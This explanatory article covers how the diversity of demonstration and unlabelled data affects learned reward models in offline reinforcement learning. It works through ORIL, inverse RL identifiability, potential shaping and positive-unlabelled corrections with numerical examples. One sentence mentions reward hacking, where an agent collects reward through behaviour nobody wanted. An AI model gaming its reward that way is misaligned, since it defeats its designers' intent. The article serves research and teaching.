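# How the diversity of demonstration data affects learned reward models in offline reinforcement learning

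## What is a learned reward model, and what counts as diverse data?

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a program to act using only a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Trials are slow on a physical robot and dangerous in a hospital, while logs of past behaviour often exist already. Many of those logs lack rewards, though. One remedy is to learn a reward function, called a reward model, from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone or something attempting the task, and use it to fill in the missing rewards.

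Varied data should help a learned reward model distinguish good behaviour from bad, since a dataset of only successes contains no bad behaviour for comparison. This is hard to check for two reasons. Researchers use "diverse" for at least four properties of a dataset, and the data used to train the reward model are usually also used to train the policy, so the policy can improve even if the reward model does not.

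### The decision problem

In the standard vocabulary set out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a state is the situation at one moment. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, the state is the joint angles of the arm and the positions of the blocks. An action is what the arm does next, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. A policy is the rule for acting, which gives a probability to each action in each state. The true reward is the number the designer wants the arm to collect, say 1 for every step on which the stack stands and 0 for every other step.

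The return is the sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 400 steps, an arm that finishes a lasting stack at step 100 earns a return of about 34.8, while one that finishes at step 300 earns about 3.1. The value of a policy is its expected return.

To describe data, we also need a policy's visitation distribution, or occupancy measure. This is the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, again with later steps discounted: d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A skilled arm spends much of its time with a block in the gripper or on the stack, while an arm that moves at random spends nearly all of its time with an empty gripper.

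### From demonstrations to a policy in three steps

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that designers who write a reward by hand often have only a loose description of the goal, and that a poor formula can lead to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Demonstrating the task is easier. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so demonstrations do not identify a single one, but they do give the learner evidence about the reward.

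Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) built a clear example of the pipeline, called ORIL, in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They used a simulated arm that manipulates blocks in a basket 20 centimetres square and observes the scene through small images. For each of four tasks they had 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They set aside between 161 and 298 successful episodes per task as expert demonstrations. The remaining episodes, including most of the successful ones, became unlabelled data, meaning recordings of mixed or unknown quality with no reward attached.

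ORIL first learns a reward by training a classifier R(s), with outputs between 0 and 1, to separate expert states from unlabelled ones. Training minimises the average of −log R(s) over expert states plus the average of −log(1 − R(s)) over unlabelled states. The classifier's output then serves as the reward, and a reward model of this type is called a discriminator reward. With unlimited data, the best possible output at a state is p/(p + q), where p and q are the state's frequencies in the expert and unlabelled sets. For example, a state that makes up 3 per cent of expert records and 1 per cent of unlabelled ones would get a reward of 0.75.

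In the second step, the reward model labels every stored state in both sets. Żołna and colleagues trained the model on only half of the unlabelled episodes because a model that labels its own training data tends to assign overconfident rewards.

In the third step, ORIL runs offline RL on the labelled data, using an algorithm called critic-regularised regression. A second network, the critic, uses the learned rewards to estimate the return that follows from each action. The policy then imitates a stored action only where the critic estimates a higher return for it than for an action the policy would have chosen.

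Removing the critic leaves behaviour cloning, the main alternative to the whole pipeline, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state. It needs no reward, but it cannot tell good recordings from bad, so its user must decide what to copy. On the Slide task, where every step with the task complete earned 1 and an episode lasted 400 steps, Żołna and colleagues measured an average return of 181 for cloning the demonstrations alone and 103 for cloning all the data. On Stack Banana, cloning all the data did better, with 210 against 129 for the demonstrations alone. ORIL reached 214 on Slide and 257 on Stack Banana, while the same offline RL algorithm with the true reward reached 312 and 300.

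Cloning still does very well on expert data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) places datasets on a range from pure expert data to data spread over all states and actions. At the expert end, cloning's shortfall against the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. But cloning has trouble in states far from the recordings. For example, if the arm knocks a block sideways and no demonstrator ever did, it has no recorded action to copy.

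### Distribution shift and pessimism

Offline RL has its own version of that problem. A learned policy that differs from the recorded behaviour will visit different states and take different actions, a mismatch called distribution shift. The learning algorithm makes this worse because it selects the action with the highest estimated return, and the estimates are least reliable for actions that are rare in the data. Some of those estimates will be too high by chance, and selecting the maximum favours them. Offline RL cannot correct them as online learning would, by having the arm try the overrated action and fail.

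More data of the wrong kind will not fix this, as a two-action example from Chen and colleagues shows. One action has a true average reward of 1 and the other has 0, and each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset has N − 1 records of the good action and one of the bad action. An algorithm that picks the action with the higher recorded average loses at least 0.075 in expected reward however large N becomes, because the bad action's only record can be high enough by chance to make that action look better.

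The standard defence is pessimism, which assigns low value to whatever the data do not support. In the two-action case, the algorithm subtracts a penalty of √(2 ln(4A/δ)/n) from each action's average, where A is the number of actions, n is the number of records of that action and δ is the accepted chance of error. With A = 2, δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.10 for the good action and 3.19 for the bad one. The bad action would need a recorded reward of roughly 4.1 to be chosen, which happens about twice in 100,000 tries.

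For problems with many steps, algorithms apply the same idea to long-run values. Some subtract a penalty from the value of each rarely recorded state-action pair before passing that value back to earlier states. Others keep the learned policy close to the policy that produced the data. Critic-regularised regression does this by imitating only recorded actions.

### Four kinds of diversity

The most important kind of diversity in offline RL theory is coverage, which is how much of the relevant range of states and actions the data contain. Recordings of a robot arm approaching blocks from every side cover more than recordings of one fixed approach.

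Range of quality is a separate property. A dataset may contain clean stacks, clumsy stacks and dropped blocks, or only clean stacks. Quality and coverage tend to trade off. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes two extremes. A fully random policy tries many actions, but only in the states that random motion can reach, which for the arm would include very few half-built towers. A fixed rule of thumb may reach useful states, but it takes only one action in each, so the data contain no alternatives to compare.

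Variety of demonstrators concerns who produced the recordings. Ten operators may grip, lift and place in ten different ways, all of them good, but in practice they also differ in skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) observes that crowd-sourced datasets inevitably mix levels of expertise, and that imitation algorithms typically treat all demonstrators as equally good. Studies that add demonstrators have therefore often widened the range of quality too, intentionally or not.

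The remaining kind is variety of tasks or environments. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) splits the probability of a recorded step into the policy, the rule for the next state and the rule for the reward, which helps show why this kind differs from the others. Different operators in the same workshop change only the policy. Heavier blocks or a slippery table change the next-state rule, because the same action can have a different result. A new goal, such as building a row instead of a tower, changes the reward rule, so even a perfect demonstration of laying a row is a poor example of building a tower. This change disturbs a reward model much more than an unfamiliar grip does.

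### Diverse experts or diverse extras?

Any of these kinds of variety can occur in the expert demonstrations or in the unlabelled data that researchers add to them, and titles and abstracts often don't make clear which data is varied. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the diverse demonstrations are imperfect recordings, not demonstrations from many kinds of expert as the title might suggest. The method extracts useful behaviour from them that deviates from the expert's. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) has the same arrangement, but the word "auxiliary" makes its title clearer.

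With a discriminator reward, new expert demonstrations widen the set of states that training pushes towards 1, while new unlabelled episodes widen the set it pushes towards 0. For example, if a new expert operator grips from the left, such grips start to earn reward. New unlabelled episodes give the model useful examples of failure if they contain mostly fumbles, but if they contain many good stacks, those stacks get the wrong training label.

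Researchers also use unlabelled data to train the policy, which complicates almost every experiment in this area. In ORIL, the data train the reward model and then the critic and the policy. Żołna and colleagues held the demonstrations for one task, Insertion, at 189 and added more and more unlabelled episodes, and the policy eventually reached expert level. This result does not show whether the reward model improved, because the same episodes also gave policy training more behaviour to select from. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varies the reward model's training data while keeping the policy's data the same.

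### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* divides this number by that of a reference dataset of equal size from the same environment, and calls the ratio SACo. It also measures quality with TQ, which rescales a dataset's average return so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best known policy scores 1. Across 150 datasets from six simple environments, expert data had high TQ and low SACo, while random data had low TQ and high SACo. Data recorded throughout an agent's training, including early mistakes, scored reasonably well on both.

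The same experiments trained nine algorithms on those datasets. Behaviour cloning did well only with high TQ. Standard value-learning methods without pessimism needed high SACo, and methods that keep the policy near the data coped if either score was high. The datasets came with true rewards, so the results cover policy learning but not learned reward models.

Entropy refines the count by measuring how evenly the records are spread across pairs. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of records on each pair, and it is largest when every pair appears equally often.

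Both measures are hard to apply to real robots, whose states are continuous and almost never repeat exactly. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) groups similar records into clusters and examines how the data are distributed across them. On simulated legged robots, expert data bunched together, while data from middling policies spread more widely. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a cruder measure, the volume of a box that stretches from the smallest to the largest recorded value in each dimension. Two records at opposite corners are enough to produce the box's full volume. The paper says that state coverage is extremely hard to estimate reasonably, because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and the limits of the state space may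 be unknown.

A deeper objection is that counts and entropy don't distinguish useful variety from useless variety. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of factory scheduling, found that the dataset with the most records around the states a good policy would visit covered only about half as many distinct pairs as random data.

The concentrability coefficient avoids this by measuring coverage relative to a policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues define it as the smallest number C such that d(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state-action pair, where d is the policy's visitation distribution and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the data. If the data match the policy's distribution exactly, C is 1. If the policy ever uses a pair that is missing from the data, C is infinite.

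For example, a simplified block-stacking task might have five stages (reach, grasp, lift, align, release) with four possible actions at each, which makes 20 state-action pairs. The expert takes one particular action per stage and, ignoring discounting, spends a fifth of its time on each. A narrow dataset of 1,000 records, all from the expert, has 200 records on each of the expert's five pairs, while a broad dataset of the same size has 50 on each of the 20. For the expert's pairs, the ratio of the expert's share of time to the dataset's share of records is 0.2/0.2 = 1 with the narrow dataset and 0.2/0.05 = 4 with the broad one.

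A variant policy copies the expert except at the align stage, where it rotates the block first. The narrow dataset has no record of that action, so the ratio is 0.2/0 and C is infinite. C is still 4 for the broad dataset. The table adds a third dataset made up of half expert records and half evenly spread ones.

| Dataset (1,000 records) | Distinct pairs | Entropy | C for the expert | C for the variant |
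|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 1.61 | 1 | infinite |
| Broad | 20 | 3.00 | 4 | 4 |
| Half and half | 20 | 2.68 | 1.6 | 8 |

The broad and mixed datasets contain the same number of distinct pairs, but they differ considerably in how well they cover the expert's policy. In the guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for a single decision, the number of records a pessimistic algorithm needs grows in proportion to C, so if C is four times as large, the algorithm needs about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

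Older theory required a finite coefficient for all policies at once. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains why few real datasets could meet this requirement. In the game of Go, for example, almost every state-action pair is reachable under some policy, and covering them all evenly would take an enormous amount of data. Newer results require coverage of only one good policy, which expert data provide almost by definition.

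That relaxation suits policy learning but may not suit reward learning. The narrow dataset has the best possible coefficient for the expert but contains no examples of mistakes, so a small C doesn't ensure that a reward model could recognise one.

### Discriminating is more than fitting the data

A reward model is discriminating if it ranks better behaviour above worse, including behaviour absent from its training data. For the arm, a steady placement should score higher than a wobbly one even if both start from a position that isn't in any recording.

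Low training error does not guarantee this, and for a discriminator reward it can mean the opposite. Camera images rarely repeat, so a large network can memorise which images came from the demonstrations, output 1 for those and 0 for everything else, and reach the lowest possible error. Żołna and colleagues left most successful episodes in the unlabelled set, so a model that reached this error would give those successes the same 0 as failures such as a dropped block.

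They tested this limiting case by skipping the reward model and giving every expert state a reward of 1 and every unlabelled state a reward of 0. On Slide, the resulting policy earned 58, against 214 for ORIL with its learned reward. On Stack Banana the gap was smaller, 208 against 257. ORIL's reward model was designed to fit the labels less exactly. Random alterations to the images made memorising harder, and a corrected training loss allowed for successes among the unlabelled episodes.

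The method used to discourage memorising also matters. Another version of ORIL penalised the classifier for telling the two sets apart by the opening moments of an episode, before the arm has done anything that could be judged. It scored 224 on Slide, about the same as the main version, but only 178 on Stack Banana, below the flat labels. These scores are returns of trained policies, averaged over three runs, so they test the ranking of behaviour only indirectly, through the offline RL step that follows it.

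## What can demonstrations reveal about the reward?

Even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward partly undetermined. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, has always had this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another reward that always fits, which assigns 0 to the demonstrator's action in each state and −1 to every other action. This reward ranks behaviour only by its resemblance to the demonstrator's.

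### The maximum-entropy model

Demonstrators who sometimes take a second-best action reveal more, because how often they take it depends on how much worse it is. The maximum-entropy model makes this precise. It assumes that the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness, which is λ times the entropy of the action choice at each step. The number λ is the temperature. The resulting policy makes better actions exponentially more likely:

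π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of an action, its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, s′. The value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over actions. Every action has positive probability. As λ increases from near zero, the demonstrator goes from nearly always taking the best action to choosing almost at random.

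The model doesn't require people to enjoy randomness, because economists derive the same formula by assuming that each option's payoff receives a random shock, as van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*.

Suppose a block is on the table, and the demonstrator places it on the stack 80 per cent of the time and waits 20 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, the gap in value between the two actions is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, about 1.39. The frequencies do not show where the gap comes from. Placing the block might give 1.39 more immediate reward than waiting and lead to an equally good state. Or it might give the same immediate reward and lead to a state worth 1.54 more, since 1.54 discounted by γ = 0.9 is 1.39. It could even give 2 less immediate reward, if the next state were worth 3.76 more.

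Cao and colleagues work out exactly how large this ambiguity is. Rearranging the policy formula gives, at temperature 1,

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v is the value of each state. The observed probabilities fix the first term, but nothing in the behaviour fixes v. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v will do. Pick a number for each state, compute r from the formula, and a demonstrator with that reward would behave exactly as observed and would have v as its state values.

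The proof looks at the difference between the state values that the computed reward produces and the chosen v. Across states, the smallest difference is at least γ times itself, and the largest is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest difference can't be negative and the largest can't be positive, so the difference is zero in every state.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In the block-stacking task with five stages and four actions, a reward function consists of 20 numbers. The demonstrator's behaviour provides only 15 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities at each stage must add up to one. Five numbers, one per stage, therefore remain undetermined no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

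### Potential shaping

The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is a form of potential shaping, a change to a reward function that leaves the optimal policy the same. Each step adds the potential v of the current state and subtracts the discounted potential of the next one. Over an episode, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

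Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the block is always either on the table or on the stack, and γ is 0.9. When the block is on the stack, the demonstrator leaves it there 80 per cent of the time and takes it down the other 20 per cent. All three rewards listed in the table produce this behaviour at temperature 1.

| Block's position and action | Probability | Log-policy reward | Reward for moving the block | Reward for a standing stack |
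|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, place on stack | 0.8 | −0.22 | 13.86 | 0 |
| Table, wait | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack, wait | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Stack, take down | 0.2 | −1.61 | −13.86 | 1.54 |

Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward, r(s, a) = log π(a|s). The rewards differ widely on individual steps. For example, taking the block down gets −13.86 under one and 1.54 under another.

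The rewards give the same comparison between policies over a whole episode. If the block starts on the table, an arm that places it and leaves it there earns 13.86 more than an arm that waits forever, whichever reward is used to score them. Van der Laan and colleagues prove in general that all rewards that fit the demonstrator under the model give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the discount factor and the rules of the environment stay the same. For offline RL in the environment where the demonstrations come from, shaping therefore does no harm in itself, and a good distance between reward functions should be unaffected by it.

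The three rewards no longer agree when the environment changes. Suppose the stack becomes unsteady, so that a placed block always falls back to the table one step later. Putting the block back each time now beats waiting by 13.9 under the log-policy reward, 73.0 under the reward for moving the block and 7.3 under the reward for a standing stack. The shaping terms no longer cancel because they contain averages over next states from the old environment.

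### Picking one reward

To recover a single reward, the learner needs an extra assumption, called a normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues use Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s), where μ is a reference rule for choosing actions and g(s) is the average reward that this rule should earn in state s. Economists often use a simple version in which doing nothing has zero reward. In the example, this version selects the reward for moving the block.

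The assumption can be wrong. If the designer wanted a standing stack, waiting beside one should earn 1.54, and no further demonstration in the same environment would expose the mistake. Outside information can help. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply g. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a least-squares rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, but this rule is another convention that the demonstrations can't confirm. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails if separate shaping in each environment could make the two rewards identical.

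The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. The same 80 to 20 split implies a reward gap of 1.39 at temperature 1 and 2.77 at temperature 2, so we can't tell a careless demonstrator with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences by their choices alone. However, assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the reward and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

### Actions nobody took

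So far we have assumed that every action probability is known exactly. Real datasets contain limited records of each state, and many actions never occur. Suppose a dataset has 50 independent records of one state, all with the same action. With 95 per cent confidence, any other action has a probability below about 6 per cent. At temperature 1, that bound implies that its value is at least 2.8 below that of the recorded action. With 5,000 such records, the minimum gap rises to 7.4.

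The records set no maximum on the penalty for a missing action, though. A grip that is merely slow and a grip that crushes the block could both be missing from all 5,000 records, so the learner can't tell from their absence which is worse. Estimating probabilities by counting would give both grips a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest keeping the estimates away from zero, and their experiments use limits of 0.01 and 0.99. With two actions at those limits and a temperature of 1, the gap is about 4.6, so the size of the penalty comes from the learner's choice of limits rather than from the records.

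People also avoid actions for reasons unrelated to reward. An operator may never have thought of a certain grip, or the controls may make it awkward, and under the maximum-entropy model either would count as evidence that the grip has low value. A good fit can't rule out this mistake, because for every policy that gives each action a positive probability, there is a reward that fits it. If the demonstrator never visited a state, the absence of an action there is not evidence about that action's value.

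### Feasible reward sets

An avoided action may be bad in itself or may lead somewhere bad. To tell which, the learner must know where the action leads, and Lazzati and colleagues show what happens when the data don't contain that information. They assume that the demonstrator acts without noise, following an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. They study the whole feasible set rather than selecting one reward from it. This set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible return.

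Earlier definitions of this set required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues require optimality only in the states the demonstrator reaches. A policy that copies the demonstrator in those states never enters the others, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about what the demonstrator would do there.

Most offline datasets contain too little information even for this smaller goal. To check a candidate reward, the learner has to compare the demonstrator's action with the alternatives, but it doesn't know which states an alternative leads to if that action is missing from the data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that under partial coverage no algorithm can learn the feasible set, even from unlimited data. They propose two learnable sets instead. The inner set contains the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior under every transition model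 consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between them.

For example, suppose the demonstrator always lowers the block and it lands on the stack. A candidate reward gives 10 if the block ends on the stack, 0 if it ends on the floor, and an extra 1 for throwing it. If thrown blocks land on the floor, lowering earns 10 and throwing earns 1, so the candidate fits the demonstrations. If they land on the stack, throwing earns 11, so the demonstrator should have thrown and the candidate doesn't fit. When no recording shows a throw, either outcome is possible, so the candidate is in the outer set but not the inner one. If other recordings show that thrown blocks end on the floor, the candidate moves into the inner set.

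The person throwing the block needn't be skilled or share the demonstrator's goal. Recordings of the throws show what throwing does, while the demonstrations show what the demonstrator prefers. This is a clear theoretical reason for varied data to help reward learning. As the data cover more actions, fewer next-state rules remain possible, so the inner set never shrinks and the outer set never grows.

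Lazzati and colleagues find that when the dataset contains only the demonstrator's own behaviour, every reward in the inner set gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action, in every state the demonstrator visits. They call this severe limit a "bitter lesson". It arises because an untried action might lead to the same next state as the demonstrator's action, in which case only its immediate reward could make it worse. A reward that penalises the demonstrator's slow, careful grip but gives enough reward later to make up for it can therefore never be certain to fit. This brings IRL close to behaviour cloning. The restriction no longer applies to an action once the dataset establishes that it leads to a different next state.

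Lazzati and colleagues also give an algorithm, PIRLO, that estimates both sets from finite data. It shrinks the inner set and widens the outer one to allow for errors in the estimated next-state probabilities. Since the demonstrator is consistent, one record of each visited state is enough to learn its action there, and the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy ε. But the number of recordings needed to learn the consequences of actions grows in proportion to 1/ε².

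PIRLO can classify a candidate reward, with high probability, as fitting, not fitting or undetermined by the data. This is a useful check on the output of other IRL algorithms, but a constant reward always passes it.

### The temperature trade-off

A more random demonstrator tries more actions and visits more states, which improves coverage. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trade-off between coverage and the sharpness of the demonstrator's choices. Raising the temperature makes the demonstrator more random, which widens coverage but flattens the choice probabilities, and lowering it does the reverse.

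Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions, and the better one is worth 1 more. At temperature 0.1, the demonstrator takes the worse action about once in 22,000 visits. A handful of records shows which action the demonstrator prefers, but measuring how much better that action is would take a very large dataset. At temperature 10, the demonstrator takes the better action 52.5 per cent of the time. Both actions are now common, but it takes roughly 1,600 visits to distinguish that split from an even one with reasonable confidence. At temperature 1, the split is 73 to 27, and about 20 visits are enough to distinguish it from an even one.

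A near-perfect operator follows a narrow routine and shows clear preferences at each step, while an erratic one gives weak evidence about many more of the task's states. There is no reason to expect real operators to have a convenient temperature, and their mistakes may not follow the model. If a novice always grips too high because of a misleading camera angle, the model will treat the bad grip as a preference. More recordings of the same novice would make the learner more confident in this error.

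### IRL by classification and regression

Van der Laan and colleagues use the log-policy reward to turn IRL into ordinary supervised learning. They first clone the demonstrator's behaviour with a classifier that estimates π(a|s). The logarithm of this estimate is already a reward that fits the behaviour, so they then only need to find the shaping that satisfies the chosen normalisation.

For that, their method solves the equation

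Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)]

where the reference rule μ picks the next action a′. The algorithm starts with Q = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side for each record, fits a regression to the results and repeats. The final reward is Q(s, a) minus the average of Q over μ's actions in that state, plus g(s).

In the block example, waiting is the reference action and has a reward of zero. With the block on the table, Q for waiting satisfies Q = log 0.2 + 0.9Q, which gives −16.09. The same calculation gives −2.23 for waiting beside the stack. Q for placing the block is therefore log 0.8 + 0.9 × (−2.23), or −2.23. Subtracting −16.09 gives a reward of 13.86, as in the table.

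Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that offline imitation can't rely on a simple value function alone. Without stronger assumptions, the data it needs must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the policies the demonstrator might be following. A learner that can query the demonstrator during its own attempts avoids this requirement, but an offline learner can't make such queries. This result supports using the classifier even though the aim is a reward and a value function, which may be simpler than the demonstrator's full policy.

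The error guarantee of van der Laan and colleagues requires, among other kinds of coverage, that the demonstrator take every action with probability at least p. The classifier's part of the error bound grows as 1/√p, so it becomes ten times larger if the rarest action occurs once in 10,000 choices instead of once in 100. This is the low-temperature problem again, because a small error in a tiny probability is a large error in its logarithm.

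The data must also cover the states and actions that the reference rule would produce. This requirement resembles the concentrability coefficient, with the reference rule in place of a good policy. If the reference rule is always to wait, the largest ratio between its action probabilities and the demonstrator's is 5 when the demonstrator waits 20 per cent of the time, and 100 when the demonstrator waits 1 per cent of the time. The user can reduce this ratio by choosing a reference action that is common in the data, but only if that action's reward is known. The reference rule's long-run behaviour must also cover the states that follow the recorded actions.

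Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with five actions and a known reward. They compared it with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates values only from records of the reference action. With 200 recorded trajectories and 311 records of that action, the new method's reward correlated with the true reward at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and 6,280 records of the action, both methods reached 0.73, so sharing information across actions helped most when there were few records of the reference action.

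Another test, with 1,000 trajectories, used the same estimated policy to compute both the log-policy reward and the normalised one. The log-policy reward had a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward, and the normalised reward had a correlation of 0.72. Correlation counts differences in shaping as errors, so the low figure for the log-policy reward doesn't mean that it would rank policies badly.

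The guarantee limits the average error over the demonstrator's behaviour. An action the demonstrator takes once in a thousand visits to a state contributes only a thousandth of its squared error to the average for that state. A reward model can therefore be very wrong about rare and clumsy actions and still satisfy the guarantee, even though offline RL needs it to recognise them.

Tran and colleagues used the method to learn a reward separately from 500 recorded decisions by each simulated demonstrator, then tested each reward in states that only other demonstrators had visited. The correlation with the true reward was 0.74 in a driving task, 0.39 in a maze and 0.18 in a recommender system. It was higher in all three when they pooled the demonstrators' data.

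## Does a wider range of behaviour make the reward model more discriminating?

In inverse reinforcement learning, recordings of other behaviour help by showing what happens after actions the demonstrator did not take. A discriminator reward, the type that ORIL learns, depends on these recordings more directly because they form one of the two classes its classifier learns to separate. Adding more varied behaviour to that class can make the reward better at distinguishing good behaviour from bad, but it can also make it worse at this or cause good behaviour to be labelled as bad.

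### What the ideal classifier computes

Let d_E(s) be the share of expert records at state s, and d_U(s) the share of unlabelled records there. The part of the training loss that depends on this state's reward is −d_E log R − d_U log(1 − R). Its slope in R is −d_E/R + d_U/(1 − R), which is zero when

R(s) = d_E(s)/(d_E(s) + d_U(s))

This formula does not include the true reward. A state gets a high learned reward if it is much more common in the expert's records than in the unlabelled ones, whatever the reason.

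Suppose a robot arm has four possible states: holding a block, standing beside a finished stack, standing beside a dropped block, and holding a crushed block. The expert spends half its time in each of the first two states. The table compares a narrow unlabelled dataset, which has no examples of crushed blocks, with a broad one that includes them.

| State | Expert share | Narrow share | Reward from narrow data | Broad share | Reward from broad data |
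|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a block | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Finished stack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Dropped block | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Crushed block | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.2 | 0 |

Broad data determine the reward for a crushed block, which narrow data leave undefined. In practice, a network still outputs a reward for a state it never trained on, based on what the state looks like. A crushed block in the gripper looks much like an intact one, so the network might give it about 0.5. This matters only if the model has to label such a state. That can easily happen, because ORIL labels episodes that its reward model didn't train on, and some other algorithms label states generated by a learned simulator.

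Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, address a similar problem in reward models trained on human ratings. They train a second classifier to recognise the states where the reward model is reliable, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. But this classifier also needs recordings from the unreliable region, so the method still needs broad data.

The reward learned from broad data does not distinguish between dropping a block and crushing one. The expert never does either, so both failed states earn 0 however many recordings the dataset contains. If two clumsy arms each spend 50 per cent of their time holding a block, 30 per cent beside a finished stack and 20 per cent in a failed state, both earn an average of 0.49 per step, even if one drops blocks and the other crushes them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*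 (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that a learned reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give equal returns to two other policies whose true returns are far apart.

Even the reward ranking of the expert's own states depends on the unlabelled data. In the example, a finished stack earns more than a held block only because the unlabelled arms hold blocks more often than they finish stacks. If the narrow shares were instead 0.3 for a held block and 0.5 for a finished stack, the arm would earn more for holding a block than for stacking it.

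The kind of failure in the new recordings also matters. Doubling the narrow dataset with only recordings of crushed blocks would change the shares to 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.5, and the rewards to 0.67, 0.77, 0 and 0. The gap between holding a block and finishing the stack would shrink from 0.125 to 0.10. With enough of these recordings, every state the expert visits would earn nearly 1, and the reward would no longer reflect progress within the task. Near misses widen the gap. If the unlabelled arms usually pick up the block and then drop it, with shares of 0.7, 0.05, 0.25 and 0, the first two rewards are 0.42 and 0.91. The most useful failures for a discriminator reward are therefore those that start like the expert's behaviour and then go wrong.

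### Successes among the unlabelled data

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) calls successful episodes that are labelled negative "false negatives". It studies generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an online method that alternates between training a policy and training a classifier to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. As the policy improves, more of its episodes succeed, and the classifier can tell the successful ones from the expert's only by irrelevant details. In the worst case, successful episodes receive as little reward as failed ones.

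Offline, the unlabelled set is fixed, but it may contain successes from the beginning. Suppose a fraction η of the unlabelled records comes from successes like the expert's and the rest from failures. A state that only successful episodes reach then receives a reward of 1/(1 + η) instead of 1, or 0.8 if η is a quarter. The order of the states stays the same, because the reward still rises as a state becomes more typical of success than of failure. With unlimited data, false negatives only compress the range of rewards. They do serious damage when data is limited and a large network can memorise the demonstrations.

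Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for false negatives by treating the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures. Ideally, the reward model would minimise

η E_E[−log R] + (1 − η) E_F[−log(1 − R)]

where E_E is an average over successes and E_F an average over failures. Nobody has a set of known failures, but the average over unlabelled data, E_U, is η times the average over successes plus 1 − η times the average over failures. The second term is therefore

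(1 − η) E_F[−log(1 − R)] = E_U[−log(1 − R)] − η E_E[−log(1 − R)]

The right-hand side can be estimated from demonstrations and unlabelled data alone. Minimising the full loss state by state gives R(s) = η d_E(s)/d_U(s), the probability that a record of that state comes from a success. The narrow data in the example fit a mixture with η = 0.6, so the corrected rewards are 0.6 for holding a block, 1 for a finished stack and 0 for a dropped block. The correction widens the gap between finishing a stack and holding a block from 0.125 (0.625 against 0.5) to 0.4.

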